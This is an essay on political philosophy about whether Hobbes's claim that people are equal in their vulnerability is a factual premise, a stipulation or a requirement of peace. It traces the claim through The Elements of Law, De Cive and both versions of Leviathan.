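# Is Hobbes's Premise of Equal Vulnerability a Fact or a Requirement of Peace?

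## The question and the argument it belongs to

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the civil wars of the 1640s and came to think almost any government better than none. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people can live securely in peace only under a sovereign, a person or assembly with undivided and unlimited authority. He had set out earlier versions of the argument in *The Elements of Law* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642), and he revised it for a Latin *Leviathan* in 1668. His argument is one of the earliest full statements of social contract theory, which justifies political arrangements by the agreement that free and equal people would make.

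In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition), Hobbes writes that people are by nature so nearly equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by stealth or with the help of others. This looks like a factual claim that could be tested. But in chapter 15 he adds that people must acknowledge one another as equals by nature even if nature has made them unequal. Someone whose argument depends on a fact does not usually tell readers to grant it whether or not it is true. Working out what kind of claim Hobbes was making requires some idea of the argument around it.

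### Hobbes's argument in outline

Hobbes begins by asking how people would live with no common power over them. This is the state of nature, which *Leviathan* calls the natural condition of mankind, and he concludes that it is a state of war. Kinch Hoekstra, a historian of political thought, points out in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* (2007) that for Hobbes people are in this condition whenever they lack a commonwealth, which can happen after a government collapses as well as before anyone sets one up. Hobbes's examples are civil war, the peoples of America (who he believed had no government beyond small families), and kings, whom he compares to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. He did not think the whole world had ever been in this condition at once.

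In Hobbes's argument, equality leads to the first step towards war because equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. If two people want something they cannot share, each thinks he has a chance of it, neither gives way, and they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house must then expect others to come in force, take it and perhaps kill him, and the new occupant faces the same danger from others. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". The most reasonable response to it is to strike first and keep mastering other people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Because some people enjoy conquest and will carry on past that point, even those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long by defence alone.

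Hobbes adds glory to competition and diffidence as a cause of conflict. Everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and people will fight over a word or a smile that suggests they don't. Hobbes defines war as the whole time in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance of peace, even when no battle is under way. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. During war nobody can count on keeping what he produces, so there is little or no farming, building or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

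The three causes support one another, and Hoekstra thinks Hobbes benefits from having more than one. Earlier writers had tended to treat people as basically competitive, or timid, or proud. On Hobbes's account, any of these traits leads to conflict, and a mixed population reaches it faster because the timid have more to fear when the proud are around. The premises have to hold generally, but not of every person.

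Modern readers have often compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would do better if all held back but each does better by attacking. A familiar objection is that people who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate by answering good treatment with good and bad with bad, and then they would seem to need no sovereign. Hoekstra answers that such cooperation needs early encounters in which little is at stake, whereas in the state of nature the first meeting may well be one of killing or dying, and there may be no second. This answer depends on how easily people can kill one another, but not obviously on their being equal.

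Chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, moves from what people will do in this condition to what they may do and have reason to do. The right of nature is each person's liberty to use his own power as he judges best to preserve his life. Since almost anything might help, the right extends in practice to everything, "even to one another's body". A law of nature is a rule, found by reason, that forbids a person to destroy his life or take away the means of preserving it. A right leaves him free to act or not, while a law binds him to one of the two.

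The first law is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and where there is none, Hobbes allows people every advantage of war. The second requires each person to lay down his right to all things when others are willing to do the same, and to be content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. The third is to keep covenants, which are agreements where at least one side must be trusted to perform later. Even in the state of nature, these laws oblige people to want peace and to try sincerely for it, but they don't oblige anyone to disarm alone and become prey.

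But where nobody can enforce a promise, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Hobbes's solution, in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, is a covenant of everyone with everyone. Each gives up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same, and agrees to count whatever that ruler does as his own act. The ruler is the sovereign, everyone else is a subject, and the people so united are a commonwealth. The sovereign can use their combined strength to frighten them into keeping their promises.

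Hobbes calls this a commonwealth by institution. He also recognises commonwealth by acquisition, in which people submit to someone who already has their lives in his power, such as a conqueror. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, the only difference he sees between the two is that people institute a sovereign from fear of one another and submit to a conqueror from fear of him. The sovereign's rights are the same in both cases. A conqueror gains these rights when the defeated person promises obedience in return for his life and bodily liberty, not through victory alone. A captive in chains who has promised nothing may justly kill his captor and leave. Hobbes also discusses a more extreme case, irresistible power, which he says in *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive* carries a right to rule those who cannot resist it.

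### Equality of ability, of right, and in acknowledgement

Hobbes uses the language of equality for several different things, which Hoekstra (2013), in *Hobbesian Equality*, takes up one at a time.

Equality of ability concerns people's powers of body and mind. In his earlier works, Hobbes lists these powers as strength, experience, reason and passion. The claim that the weakest can kill the strongest is a claim about equality of ability, because it concerns what people can do to each other.

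Equality of right concerns people's standing. In the state of nature, nobody is anyone's subject, and everybody has the same right to all things. Hoekstra denies that Hobbes derives this equal right from equal ability. On his account, Hobbes assumes that people may protect themselves by their own judgement as long as they lack security, and rough equality of force explains why they lack it and so keep the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a similar distinction, listing the similarity of people's powers among Hobbes's empirical assumptions and the right of nature among his normative ones. Two people can therefore have equal rights in the state of nature even if one is much stronger than the other.

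Equality can also be something that people grant. To acknowledge someone as an equal, in the sense that matters here, is to treat him as one in word and conduct. The members of a chess club do this when they give each other one vote apiece, without having to believe that they all play equally well. Hobbes makes such acknowledgement his ninth law of nature and calls the breach of it pride.

Equality of ability can mean either equal vulnerability or common vulnerability. Equal vulnerability is the claim that people are about equally exposed to being killed by one another. Common vulnerability is the weaker claim that everyone can be killed by others, though some much more easily. Taken strictly, the premise that the weakest can kill the strongest establishes only common vulnerability, because the weakest might rarely succeed.

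Hoekstra illustrates the gap with two imaginary people, Alpha and Gamma. Suppose in a fight Alpha has a 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha. Each is vulnerable to the other, but if they have some idea of the odds, they will behave differently. Alpha might advance to take something while Gamma backs off, and over time one may come to dominate. Even if they have no idea, Gamma will do worse on average.

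The difference could be much larger, with Alpha having only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in any one fight and Gamma a 9 in 10 chance. If Alpha must fight someone like Gamma every day, her chance of surviving *n* days is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is about 0.48 after a week. By then she is more likely to be dead than alive, so she has a strong reason to want a way out even though she is far stronger. The example assumes that the fights keep coming and that her advantage never grows, and one might doubt either assumption. But it does illustrate that a person can have good reason to prefer a commonwealth without being anyone's equal in power.

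Summaries of Hobbes sometimes merge the two claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, says he assumes that people are similar enough that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the rest. The point about invulnerability requires only common vulnerability, but the point about domination requires something closer to equality, or at least enough uncertainty about who is stronger that nobody can count on winning.

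### Three readings of the claim

On the factual reading, Hobbes asserts that people are in fact roughly equal in power and reasons from that premise. This equality explains why they fight, and the ninth law requires them to acknowledge an equality that already exists. Hoekstra regards this reading as the standard one and names Victor Goldschmidt among those who hold it.

The stipulative reading treats equality as an assumption built into the description of the state of nature. S. A. Lloyd argues in *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2009) that the state of nature is a condition in which nobody owes anybody obedience, so we have to posit rough equality in the qualities that would otherwise let some people dominate and emerge as natural rulers. Hobbes would then be defining the problem, and need not be reporting what he had observed about people.

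Hoekstra is the main defender of the normative reading, on which Hobbes asserts equality because peace requires people to grant it, whether or not it is true. On this reading, the ninth law explains the claim of equality in chapter 13, which Hobbes makes because he is following that law.

Guido Frilli (2025) argues in *Hobbes on Equality and Recognition* that equality in Hobbes is both a fact about people's capacities and a moral norm. He argues that it also has a psychological side, since pride and resentment distort how people see their own standing.

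The choice matters for more than interpreting one chapter, because the readings differ in what could undermine Hobbes's argument. If equality is a factual premise, a change in the facts could make it false. For example, if AI gave a few people so much power that no one else could threaten them, then on this reading his account of how people come to war, and from war to the covenant, would lose one of its starting points. A moderate advantage would make the premise false if it says that people are equally vulnerable, but if it says only that everyone is vulnerable, it would hold until someone was practically out of others' reach.

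On the stipulative reading, such a world would not show that Hobbes had said anything false. His description would not apply to it, and the worry would be whether the description still applies to anything we care about. It is less clear what follows on the normative reading. People who think themselves equal may keep refusing peace on unequal terms however weak they are, which is a reason to keep granting them equality. But someone who has nothing to fear from their refusal might see no reason to grant it. On any of the readings, Hobbes still has commonwealth by acquisition, which starts from one party having the other's life in its power. A great inequality could therefore undermine his account of how people institute a government and leave his account of conquest largely intact.

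## What Hobbes wrote about equality in 1640 and 1642

### What "equal by nature" meant before Hobbes

Most educated readers in 1640 knew the claim that people are equal by nature, but they would not have taken it to mean that the weak can kill the strong. Its best-known source was Roman law. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, wrote that everyone was born free under natural law, and that slavery arose later under the law of nations, the rules Romans thought all peoples shared. He also wrote that slaves are not persons under civil law, but that everyone is equal under natural law. Both remarks concern legal status, and Richard Keyser (2020) prints them under the heading of slavery in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*. Roman lawyers saw no difficulty in accepting them and keeping slaves.

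Christian writers used the idea in much the same way. Augustine held that God gave human beings dominion over animals and not over one another, and that slavery was a punishment for sin, but he still thought slaves should obey their masters. In *On Manumission and Redemption* (c. 600), Gregory I justified freeing some of his serfs by arguing that nature had made them free and the law of nations had put them in servitude. In his *Pastoral Rule*, he advised people in authority to think about "the equality of their nature" rather than the power of their rank. CBE International's *Equality and Pastoral Rule* describes his view that a ruler who forgets this equality falls into pride. Hobbes later used the word "pride" for refusing to acknowledge others as equals.

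By the early seventeenth century the formula was standard among Jesuit theologians, including Luis de Molina, Roberto Bellarmino and Francisco Suárez. Hoekstra points out that they mostly used it to support obedience. If nobody is born subject to anyone else, subjection must come from something people have chosen or done, and a writer can then argue that they have done so. The royalist Robert Filmer opened *Patriarcha* (c. 1630) by attacking the common opinion that people are naturally equal and free, which he found even among defenders of kings.

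The main exception was Aristotle, who thought some people were naturally fit to command and others to serve. Even many of his later followers had abandoned this view, and Thomas Aquinas had tried to combine it with a belief in natural equality. Hobbes presents Aristotle's doctrine as the prevailing one, and Hoekstra thinks this encouraged the mistaken belief that no one had challenged it before Hobbes.

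The old formula became dangerous to people of rank during the civil war. In 1646 John Lilburne, a leader of the radical Leveller movement, wrote that men and women were by nature "equal and alike in power, dignity, authority, and majesty". Teresa Bejan (2021), in *What Was the Point of Equality?*, argues that the Levellers used familiar words to make a much more controversial claim. They meant that commoners were on a par with lords, as lords were with one another, and should have the same standing before the law.

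In *First Among Equals* (2026), Bejan treats Hobbes as one of the philosophers responding to such movements, and Hoekstra also thinks the Levellers' demands influenced him. This is more plausible for *Leviathan* than for the earlier books, because Hobbes had finished *The Elements of Law* by May 1640 and *De Cive* by November 1641, and the Levellers became active around 1645. But he already knew that people resent being looked down on. Hoekstra notes that Hobbes remarked in the preface to his 1629 translation of Thucydides that when a few people rule, those among them who feel undervalued bear it badly, and sedition follows.

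Writers had called people naturally equal before 1640, but Hobbes gave an unusual reason for it. He based their equality on how easily they can kill one another.

### *The Elements of Law* (1640)

The argument begins in chapter 14 of the first part, where Hobbes asks how secure people are from one another's violence in the state of nature. He says there is "little odds" of strength or knowledge among adults, meaning little advantage of one over another. He also says that a person who is weaker in body, wit or both can easily destroy the power of a stronger one, because it takes little force to end a life. From these two factual claims he concludes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", and he adds that someone who claims no more than this may count as moderate.

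This is a strange conclusion to draw from those premises. Hoekstra stresses that Hobbes says people ought to admit they are equal, not that they are equal, though Hobbes's heading for the passage does say they are. One possible reading is that people ought to admit equality as they ought to admit that a sum is right, because the evidence supports it. On that reading, Hobbes overstates his evidence, since a small advantage is still an advantage and being able to kill a stronger person doesn't make someone equally strong.

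Or perhaps he means that someone whom anybody could kill would be foolish to insist on being treated as a superior. This reading doesn't require strict equality, and it fits the remark about moderation, which concerns how much people claim for themselves. But it relies on two claims that Hobbes makes only later, within a page: that people have strong reason to avoid death, and that claims to superiority lead to fights. The word "ought" cannot yet refer to a law of nature, because Hobbes introduces those only in the following chapter. In the 1640 text, then, he moves from a fact about vulnerability to a requirement without explaining the connection.

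The next three sections of the chapter give an early version of the causes of conflict that *Leviathan* calls competition, diffidence and glory. Some people hope for superiority even when they are weaker, and signs of contempt lead to fights over who is pre-eminent. When people want something they can neither share nor divide, Hobbes says, the stronger must have it, and only battle can decide who that is. He evidently doesn't think two people are always equal in power. Most people, he writes, attack with "no assurance of odds", so the war depends partly on nobody being sure of winning.

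Hobbes then derives the right to all things, in sections 6 to 10, as follows:

1. By a necessity of their nature, people want what is good for them and try to avoid what is bad, above all death.
2. It is therefore not against reason for someone to do all he can to preserve his body, and what is not against reason is what people call a right.
3. A right to an end would be useless without the means, so he also has a right to whatever is necessary to preserve himself.
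4. He is himself the judge of how great the danger is and of which means are necessary.
5. Whatever he wants, he judges to be good for him, and he may judge that it will help to preserve him at some time or other. He therefore has a right to everything.

Only the first step is plainly a claim about how people behave. The second turns it into a claim about what they have a right to do, and it depends on Hobbes's understanding of a right as a "blameless liberty", which leaves others free to resist. The fifth might seem to prove too much, because a person can want something without thinking that his life depends on it. Hobbes answers that nobody else is in a position to overrule that person.

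That answer comes from the fourth step. If it were unreasonable for me to judge my own danger, someone else would have to judge it for me. But if he may judge what concerns me, I may for the same reason judge what concerns him, including his verdict about my danger. The argument requires that neither of us have authority over the other from the start, but it doesn't depend on which of us is stronger. Hobbes brings in strength only when he considers what the right is worth. He says a right to everything is of little use when somebody "as strong, or stronger" has a right to the same things.

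Hobbes uses equality of strength as a premise again at the end of the chapter, where he explains why people should look for a way out of the war. Given the "equality of strength and other natural faculties of men", he argues, nobody has enough might to preserve himself for long while the war lasts, and so reason requires everyone to seek peace. Here the premise must be factual, because whether a person can keep himself alive by force depends on what other people can do to him, not on how he regards them. The argument requires only that even the strongest cannot hold out for long, which is a weaker claim than strict equality.

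The wording gives some support to the stipulative reading. Hobbes writes that "it is supposed" from people's equality that nobody can secure himself, and a little earlier that "we suppose" a contest between natural equals. However, he may only be recalling what he thinks he has already shown, and he makes the same point in *De Cive* without the verb "suppose".

### The law against pride

Hobbes returns to equality in chapter 17, this time as a law of nature. He has already argued in chapter 16 that people must not show hatred or contempt for one another, because they would sooner fight than put up with scorn. He now says that the question of who is the better man has an answer only under government. In his view, ignorant people mistake it for a question about nature when they think one man's blood is better than another's, and Aristotle made the same mistake when he based his politics on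 natural rulers and natural servants. Hobbes adds that Aristotle's doctrine has given people excuses for disturbing the peace.

Hobbes then supposes for the sake of argument that Aristotle was right, and that some people really are masters by "inherent virtue". He argues that this would make no difference in practice, because people would never agree on who the masters were, since everyone thinks himself at least as able to govern others as they are to govern him. He adds that when finer and coarser wits have fought, as in seditions and civil wars, the coarser have mostly won. And as long as people claim more honour than they give, it is hard to see how they could live in peace. He concludes that nature has ordained "for peace sake" that everyone acknowledge others as his equals, and he calls breaking this law pride.

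The premises are still claims of fact, but they are about people's opinions of themselves and how they react to a slight. Apart from the remark about who tends to win civil wars, they have little to do with power, and none of them concerns people's ability to kill each other. Hobbes therefore argues in both chapter 14 and chapter 17 that people must grant equality, but for different reasons. If medicine or armour made the human body much harder to destroy, the reason in chapter 14 would weaken, while the one in chapter 17 would stay much the same.

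In the rest of the chapter, Hobbes says that anyone who wants to keep a right when he makes peace, such as the right to defend his body or to use water and air, must allow everyone else to keep it too. Otherwise he has not acknowledged them as equals, because acknowledging equal worth involves giving equal benefit and respect. Where people cannot divide a thing or use it in common, they should take turns or draw lots.

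Hobbes also allows people to give up this equality. If someone sees reason to make himself another's inferior, the other does nothing wrong by treating him as one from then on. The law therefore seems to protect standing, which a person can renounce. It can't be about strength, because a strong man who agrees to serve is no weaker than before.

Like the other laws of nature, this one doesn't require anyone to make himself prey, so a peaceable person in the state of nature need not offer equal terms to someone about to attack him.

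### *De Cive* (1642)

*De Cive* appeared in Latin in 1642 and in English in 1651, as *Philosophicall Rudiments Concerning Government and Society*. It covers much of the same ground as the earlier book, but here Hobbes states outright that people are equal. His argument, in chapter 1, section 3, starts from how brittle the adult human body is. When the body perishes, all its strength and wisdom perish with it, and even the weakest person can easily kill the strongest. So no one who relies on his own strength has reason to think that nature has set him above others. Hobbes then adds a principle that was not in the earlier book: "they are equalls who can doe equall things one against the other". Killing is the greatest thing anyone can do to another, he reasons, so people who can kill one another can do equal things, and all men are by nature equal.

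In 1642 Hobbes filled the gap he had left in 1640 with the principle that people who can do equal things to each other are equal, but this creates a new problem. The principle is reasonable if doing equal things means being equally likely to succeed, but the fragility of the body shows only that everyone can be killed. If it means just that each person has some way of killing the other, the equality that follows is weak.

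Hobbes ends the passage by saying that the inequality we now see comes from civil law. He can't mean physical strength, since no law makes one person stronger than another. When he returns to the point in chapter 3, his examples are riches, power and noble birth. He uses the same word first for what people can do to each other and then for their rank. A Roman lawyer or a Jesuit would have agreed with his conclusion, but probably not on the grounds that people are easily killed.

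Hobbes's description of the moderate man changes in a similar way. In 1640, the moderate man claimed no more than equality. In *De Cive*, Hobbes calls him temperate because he allows others as much as he allows himself, and says that he "rightly values his power", while the vainglorious man has a false opinion of his own strength. Moderation now includes judging one's own power correctly, which fits the factual reading better than anything in the earlier book does.

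In 1642 Hobbes derives the right to all things by the same steps as in 1640, except that when he argues that I may judge another man's affairs if he may judge mine, he adds the reason that "we are equall by nature". This clause makes better sense if "equal" has its older meaning, that nobody has authority over anybody else by nature, than if it means equal in power, because it is hard to see why being able to kill me should entitle a man to judge my affairs. Still, the only natural equality Hobbes has argued for so far is that of people who can kill one another, so he may be basing equal right on equal power. That would count against Hoekstra's view that he assumes the right. But the argument probably doesn't depend on the clause, since Hobbes reached the same conclusion without it in 1640.

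In a note he added to the second edition of 1647, Hobbes restricts the right somewhat. A man who claims he needs something to preserve himself, but doesn't believe it, may be breaking the laws of nature. The right to everything is thus a right to whatever a person sincerely judges he needs, and in the state of nature nobody else has the authority to correct his judgement.

Hobbes also says that no victory could end the war, because the people fighting are equal. A conqueror would remain in so much danger that it would be a miracle if even the strongest died of old age. As in *The Elements of Law*, equality is a factual premise in his argument that people should seek peace. Common vulnerability would be enough for this argument too.

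The law against pride is the eighth law of nature in *De Cive* and became the ninth in *Leviathan*. Hobbes introduces it in chapter 3 by saying that he has already shown all men to be equal by nature. He also says that Aristotle's doctrine contradicts both reason and experience. He argues that hardly anyone is so dull that he would rather be governed by others than govern himself, and that when the wiser contend with the stronger, the wiser do not usually win. Hobbes therefore objects to the doctrine both because he thinks it is wrong and because it causes trouble.

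But he then declines to rely on this. If people are equal by nature, they should acknowledge it. If they are unequal, they will still struggle for dominion, so peace requires "that they be esteemed as equall". This passage is good evidence for the normative reading of the law, since Hobbes says explicitly that the requirement would hold even if people were unequal. It is weaker evidence about the claim of equality in chapter 1, which he refers back to as something he has proved. He could believe that people are equal and also notice that the law does not depend on it.

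The second half of the argument also rests on the factual premise that people will fight over who is to rule even when their abilities differ. Hobbes has just supported this premise in the law against contempt, where he says that most men would rather lose their lives than suffer reproach. If people accepted a low place whenever they were in fact inferior, this half of the argument would no longer justify the law, whatever their physical condition.

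In the next section, Hobbes explains what it means to acknowledge people as equals when forming a society. In the 1651 English translation, it means attributing "equall Right and Power" to people who would otherwise have no reason to join. The Latin, which Hoekstra quotes, has only *aequalia*, "equal things", so the translator seems to have added the reference to power. On the Latin wording, peace requires people to offer one another the same terms, and it leaves open whether they are equally strong. In another of the notes he added in 1647, Hobbes says that some people want to live in society but are too proud to accept the equal conditions that society requires.

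## Leviathan, 1651 and 1668: chapter 13 and the ninth law of nature

### Four arguments for equality

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes no longer mentions how easily the human body breaks or the principle that people who can do equal things to one another are equals. He now gives four arguments for equality, two of them about the mind.

Hobbes admits that one man is sometimes "manifestly stronger in body, or of quicker mind" than another. But "when all is reckoned together", he says, the difference is not big enough for anyone to claim a benefit that another may not claim as well. Hoekstra objects to the natural reading of this, that everyone's strengths and weaknesses add up to about the same total, because nothing guarantees that they do. A man with a strong arm may have poor eyesight, but he may well have other strengths too, and Hobbes himself argues in the *Review and Conclusion*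 of *Leviathan* that very different talents can meet in one person. Even where a weakness offsets a strength, there is little reason to expect them to be equal.

The end of Hobbes's sentence supports a more modest reading. He measures the difference between people by what someone can claim because of it, and Hoekstra takes him to mean that being stronger or cleverer does not make others accept that you are entitled to more. Marques (2009), in *Hobbes e a medida da desigualdade entre os homens*, likewise holds that Hobbes asserts equality only relative to a purpose. On Marques's account, people are equal in that none of them can impose their will on everyone else through natural strength or intelligence. This claim is easier to defend, but it is compatible with large differences, since a man might be able to beat nine neighbours out of ten and still be unable to rule them all.

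Hobbes next claims that the weakest can kill the strongest, either "by secret machination" or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Secret attacks work because strength is of little use to someone who is asleep or unsuspecting. Marques observes that both methods make up for a weak body with mental abilities, such as planning an ambush or persuading allies. If some people were much better at these things than others, they would have a decisive advantage, so Hobbes has to argue that minds are equal too.

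Hoekstra points out that if the weak need allies to match the strong, then individually they are not equal. The strong can have allies as well. In Hobbes's favour, the allies he has in mind are "in the same danger". A man strong enough to threaten all his neighbours gives them all a reason to combine against him, so his strength partly works against him. In chapter 15, Hobbes also tells an imaginary "Foole", who sees no reason to keep promises when breaking them pays, that in a condition of war nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit without confederates. If so, even the strongest man depends on other people. But this shows only common vulnerability, not equal vulnerability, since he may need much less help than the weakest.

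Hobbes finds in the mind "yet a greater equality amongst men, than that of strength". Hoekstra calls "greater equality" an oxymoron and notes that Hobbes rejects such phrasing elsewhere. Hobbes reaches his conclusion by setting aside "the arts grounded upon words", which would include eloquence, and above all science, by which he means reasoning from general and infallible rules. He says that very few people have science, and those few only in some things. Nobody is born with it, and people don't pick it up while attending to something else, which is how they acquire prudence.

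Hobbes says that very few people have science, which is odd in an argument for equality, because an ability that few people have is about as unequal as an ability can be. His other point, that nobody is born with science, is better because he is discussing what people are like by nature. Marques adds that nobody in the state of nature could spare the time to study, and that science depends on institutions to preserve and teach it, which depend on peace. This may be true of people who have never had a government. But Hobbes also counts civil war as a state of nature, and as Hoekstra remarks, Hobbes would presumably have been a man of science during one if he had not fled.

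Leaving out eloquence is harder to justify. Hobbes relies on alliances among the weak to offset differences in strength, and a good speaker has an advantage in forming them.

That leaves prudence, or practical judgement about what is likely to follow from what. Hobbes says it is only experience, "which equall time, equally bestowes on all men", in the things they equally apply themselves to. But a fifty-year-old has had more time than a twenty-year-old, and some people pay more attention than others. Marques argues that life in the state of nature would make people apply themselves about equally, because everyone must attend to food, shelter and protection, and any carelessness could be fatal. That is a fair answer about attention, but not about age. People may also learn different amounts from the same experience. In chapter 8, as Marques notes, Hobbes treats prudence as a virtue that involves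 noticing what others usually miss, and says that "if all things were equally in all men, nothing would be prized".

Hobbes expects readers to find equality of mind hard to believe, and he blames their vanity. People will admit that many others are wittier, more eloquent or more learned, but they will hardly believe that many are as wise as themselves, because they see their own wit "at hand" and other men's "at a distance". He then uses this vanity as evidence of equality, saying that there is ordinarily no greater sign of an equal distribution than "that every man is contented with his share".

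This is very weak as an argument. Hobbes has just said that people misjudge their own wisdom, so their satisfaction with it is poor evidence of how much they have. If nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most, many of them must be wrong. Hoekstra compares them to people who consider themselves unusually attractive. Their opinion does not show that they are all equally good-looking.

Hoekstra suspects that Hobbes may be making little more than an offhand joke. Descartes had opened his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) with a similar remark about good sense, and Hobbes says only that contentment is "ordinarily" a sign of equal distribution. The joke would also be on the reader, who laughs at other people's conceit while assuming that he knows better than they do. Marques calls the end of the paragraph a rhetorical flourish that adds nothing of substance. But the observation behind it is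 serious, because if nearly everyone overrates his own wisdom, people are likely to expect too much when they compete with one another, whether or not their minds are equal.

### Equal ability or equal presumption

Hobbes next says that because people are equal in ability, they have "equality of hope" of getting what they want. On the plainest reading, this makes equal ability a cause of war. Hoekstra argues that neither equal ability nor equal hope requires the other. He thinks "equal presumption does the real work". People press their claims as if they were as good as anyone else, and this leads to a fight, which the stronger wins.

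A simple case supports him. Suppose two men want the same field, and neither can take it without a fight to the death. Their chances of winning add up to one, so at least one of them has no better than an even chance. If he judges the odds correctly and values his life more than the field, he will not fight, whether or not the two are equally strong. For both to choose to fight, at least one must overrate himself or care about the field as much as his life. Hobbes allows for both possibilities. He has just said that nearly everyone overrates his own wisdom, and he says that people pursue "principally their owne conservation", so a man may need the field to keep from starving.

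Ability still matters because it limits how far people can overrate themselves. A man may believe he can beat a neighbour who is somewhat stronger, but he would find it difficult to believe this of someone he had no chance of harming. Hoekstra accepts that marked inequality may discourage hope, and says Hobbes's argument depends on there being no natural inequalities that are overwhelming, widespread and obvious. For this step, people must be close enough in power for an optimist to expect to win, but they need not be equal.

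The later steps depend even less on equality, and some depend on inequality. People who come "with forces united" to take someone's farm can do so because together they are stronger than he is. Striking first also makes sense only if it can work. If people's powers always stayed equal, nobody could go on mastering others until he saw "no other power great enough to endanger him". Hobbes adds that such conquest "ought to be allowed", because a man needs it to preserve himself. This claim about right would apply to a strong man in danger as much as to a weak one.

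Hobbes asks readers who distrust this reasoning to consider their own behaviour. A man arms himself and seeks company for a journey, locks his doors when he goes to sleep, and locks his chests even inside his house, though he knows there are laws and armed officers to avenge any injury. This is good evidence that people distrust one another, but it hardly shows that they are equal, since the children and servants he locks his chests against need not be as strong as he is to rob him.

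Glory, the third of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, has the least to do with ability. Men fight over a slight because they disagree about one man's worth, and they could do so even if the lower opinion were correct.

### The ninth law and its two branches

The laws of nature in chapter 15 address these opinions. The eighth forbids people to show hatred or contempt for one another by "deed, word, countenance, or gesture". Someone could obey it by keeping his low opinion of others to himself. The ninth law requires more: "That every man acknowledge other for his Equall by Nature." Hobbes calls breaking this law pride, as he had in his earlier books.

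Hobbes begins by saying that the question of who is the better man has no place in the state of nature, because there, "as has been shewn before", all men are equal. He then attacks Aristotle, who, as Hobbes tells it, thought that the wiser sort were naturally worthy to command, "such as he thought himselfe to be for his Philosophy", and that men with strong bodies who were not philosophers were worthy to serve. Hobbes replies that masters and servants exist by consent, not because some people are cleverer. This fits his account of conquest, in which even a defeated man becomes a servant only when he promises to obey.

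Hobbes repeats from *De Cive* that hardly anyone would rather be governed than govern himself, and that people who think themselves wise rarely win fights. Neither point shows that everyone is equally wise. A person may want to govern himself and do it badly, and if the wise usually lose, that suggests their opponents have some other advantage. But together the points show that a claim to superior wisdom is a poor basis for government, since other people will not accept it and the person making it usually cannot enforce it.

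*A "Levelling fancy"*, a thesis on civic equality in Hobbes, argues that his laws of nature depend more on equality of mind than of body. His dispute with Aristotle supports this, since it is about wisdom and the right to rule, and Hobbes does not mention there the power of the weakest to kill the strongest.

He then derives the law in two branches:

- If nature has made people equal, "that equalitie is to be acknowledged".
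- If nature has made them unequal, people who think themselves equal will still not make peace except on equal terms, so "such equalitie must be admitted".

Nature must have made people either equal or unequal, and the law follows either way, so Hobbes could be wrong about equality and still right about the law. The reason he gives for the unequal case would be enough by itself. If people refuse unequal terms because they think themselves equal, they will do so whether or not they are right. Hobbes gives no separate reason why people who really are equal need to acknowledge it. Marques finds the passage puzzling because Hobbes seems to be proving in chapter 15 the equality he started from in chapter 13.

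Hobbes had also changed his reason slightly since 1642, when he said in *De Cive* that unequal people would struggle for dominion. In *Leviathan*, he says that people who think themselves equal will not accept less than equal terms. Hoekstra takes this to include people who think themselves superior. The new reason is more plausible because it applies even to people who only refuse to be ruled, not just to those who want to rule.

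But Hobbes himself describes an exception. A defeated man who promises obedience in return for his life accepts very unequal terms. People will probably hold out for equal terms only while they have some hope of doing better without an agreement, and that hope depends partly on their strength. So the law does not require people to be equal, but its premise may fail if they are too unequal.

### What follows from the ninth law

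The tenth law, which Hobbes says depends on the ninth, repeats the rule of *The Elements of Law* that nobody making peace may keep a right he is unwilling to let everyone else keep. The rights that everyone keeps include those needed to live well, not only to survive. Hobbes calls people who break this law arrogant and gives the Greek word for their fault, *pleonexia*, meaning a desire for more than one's share.

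The tenth law applies the acknowledgement of equality to the terms people propose. A lord may not keep a right to other men's labour unless he is content for them to have a right to his. But the law requires only that he accept others having the same right, even if he benefits more from it. A strong man might be happy for everyone to keep the right to settle quarrels with their fists. To rule that out, Hobbes would have to appeal to the first law, which requires people to seek peace.

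The eleventh law, equity, requires anyone trusted to judge between people to deal equally with them. A biased judge discourages people from using judges, and then they can settle their disputes only by war. Hobbes argues here from the need for peace and does not mention the ninth law, but the two laws are closely connected, since a judge who favoured the man he thought naturally better would deny the other man's equality.

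Hobbes makes a similar point when he says that nobody should judge his own case. Even if a man were perfectly fit to do so, equity gives both sides the same benefit, so his opponent would have to be a judge as well. As in the ninth law, Hobbes supposes that one person is superior and denies that this matters.

*A "Levelling fancy"* counts six laws concerned with acknowledging equality and gives the most weight to equity. The law against pride governs how subjects treat one another, whereas equity governs how judges apply the law and so makes equality part of how the commonwealth works. The thesis goes further and argues that equity makes natural equality the benchmark for judges. That may be right if "natural equality" means equality of standing, but a judge can treat two people equally without any view about their natural powers.

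Equal treatment need not give people equal shares. Hobbes tells people to draw lots for what they can neither divide nor share, and he counts being born first as a kind of natural lottery. In some cases, an eldest son may therefore take the whole of something indivisible without breaking the laws that require equality.

### The Latin edition of 1668

The Latin *Leviathan* differs from the English in many small ways, which R. Anthony recorded in the notes to his French translation of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1921). Several of them affect the argument of chapter 13:

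| Subject | English, 1651 | Latin, 1668 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can kill | The weakest can kill the strongest | It is rare to find a man too weak to kill the strongest |
| Contentment with one's own wisdom | Ordinarily the greatest sign of equal distribution | The best argument that minds are equal |
| Where hope comes from | Equality of ability gives equality of hope | Equality of nature gives each person hope |
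| What enemies want | Mainly survival, sometimes only pleasure | Survival |
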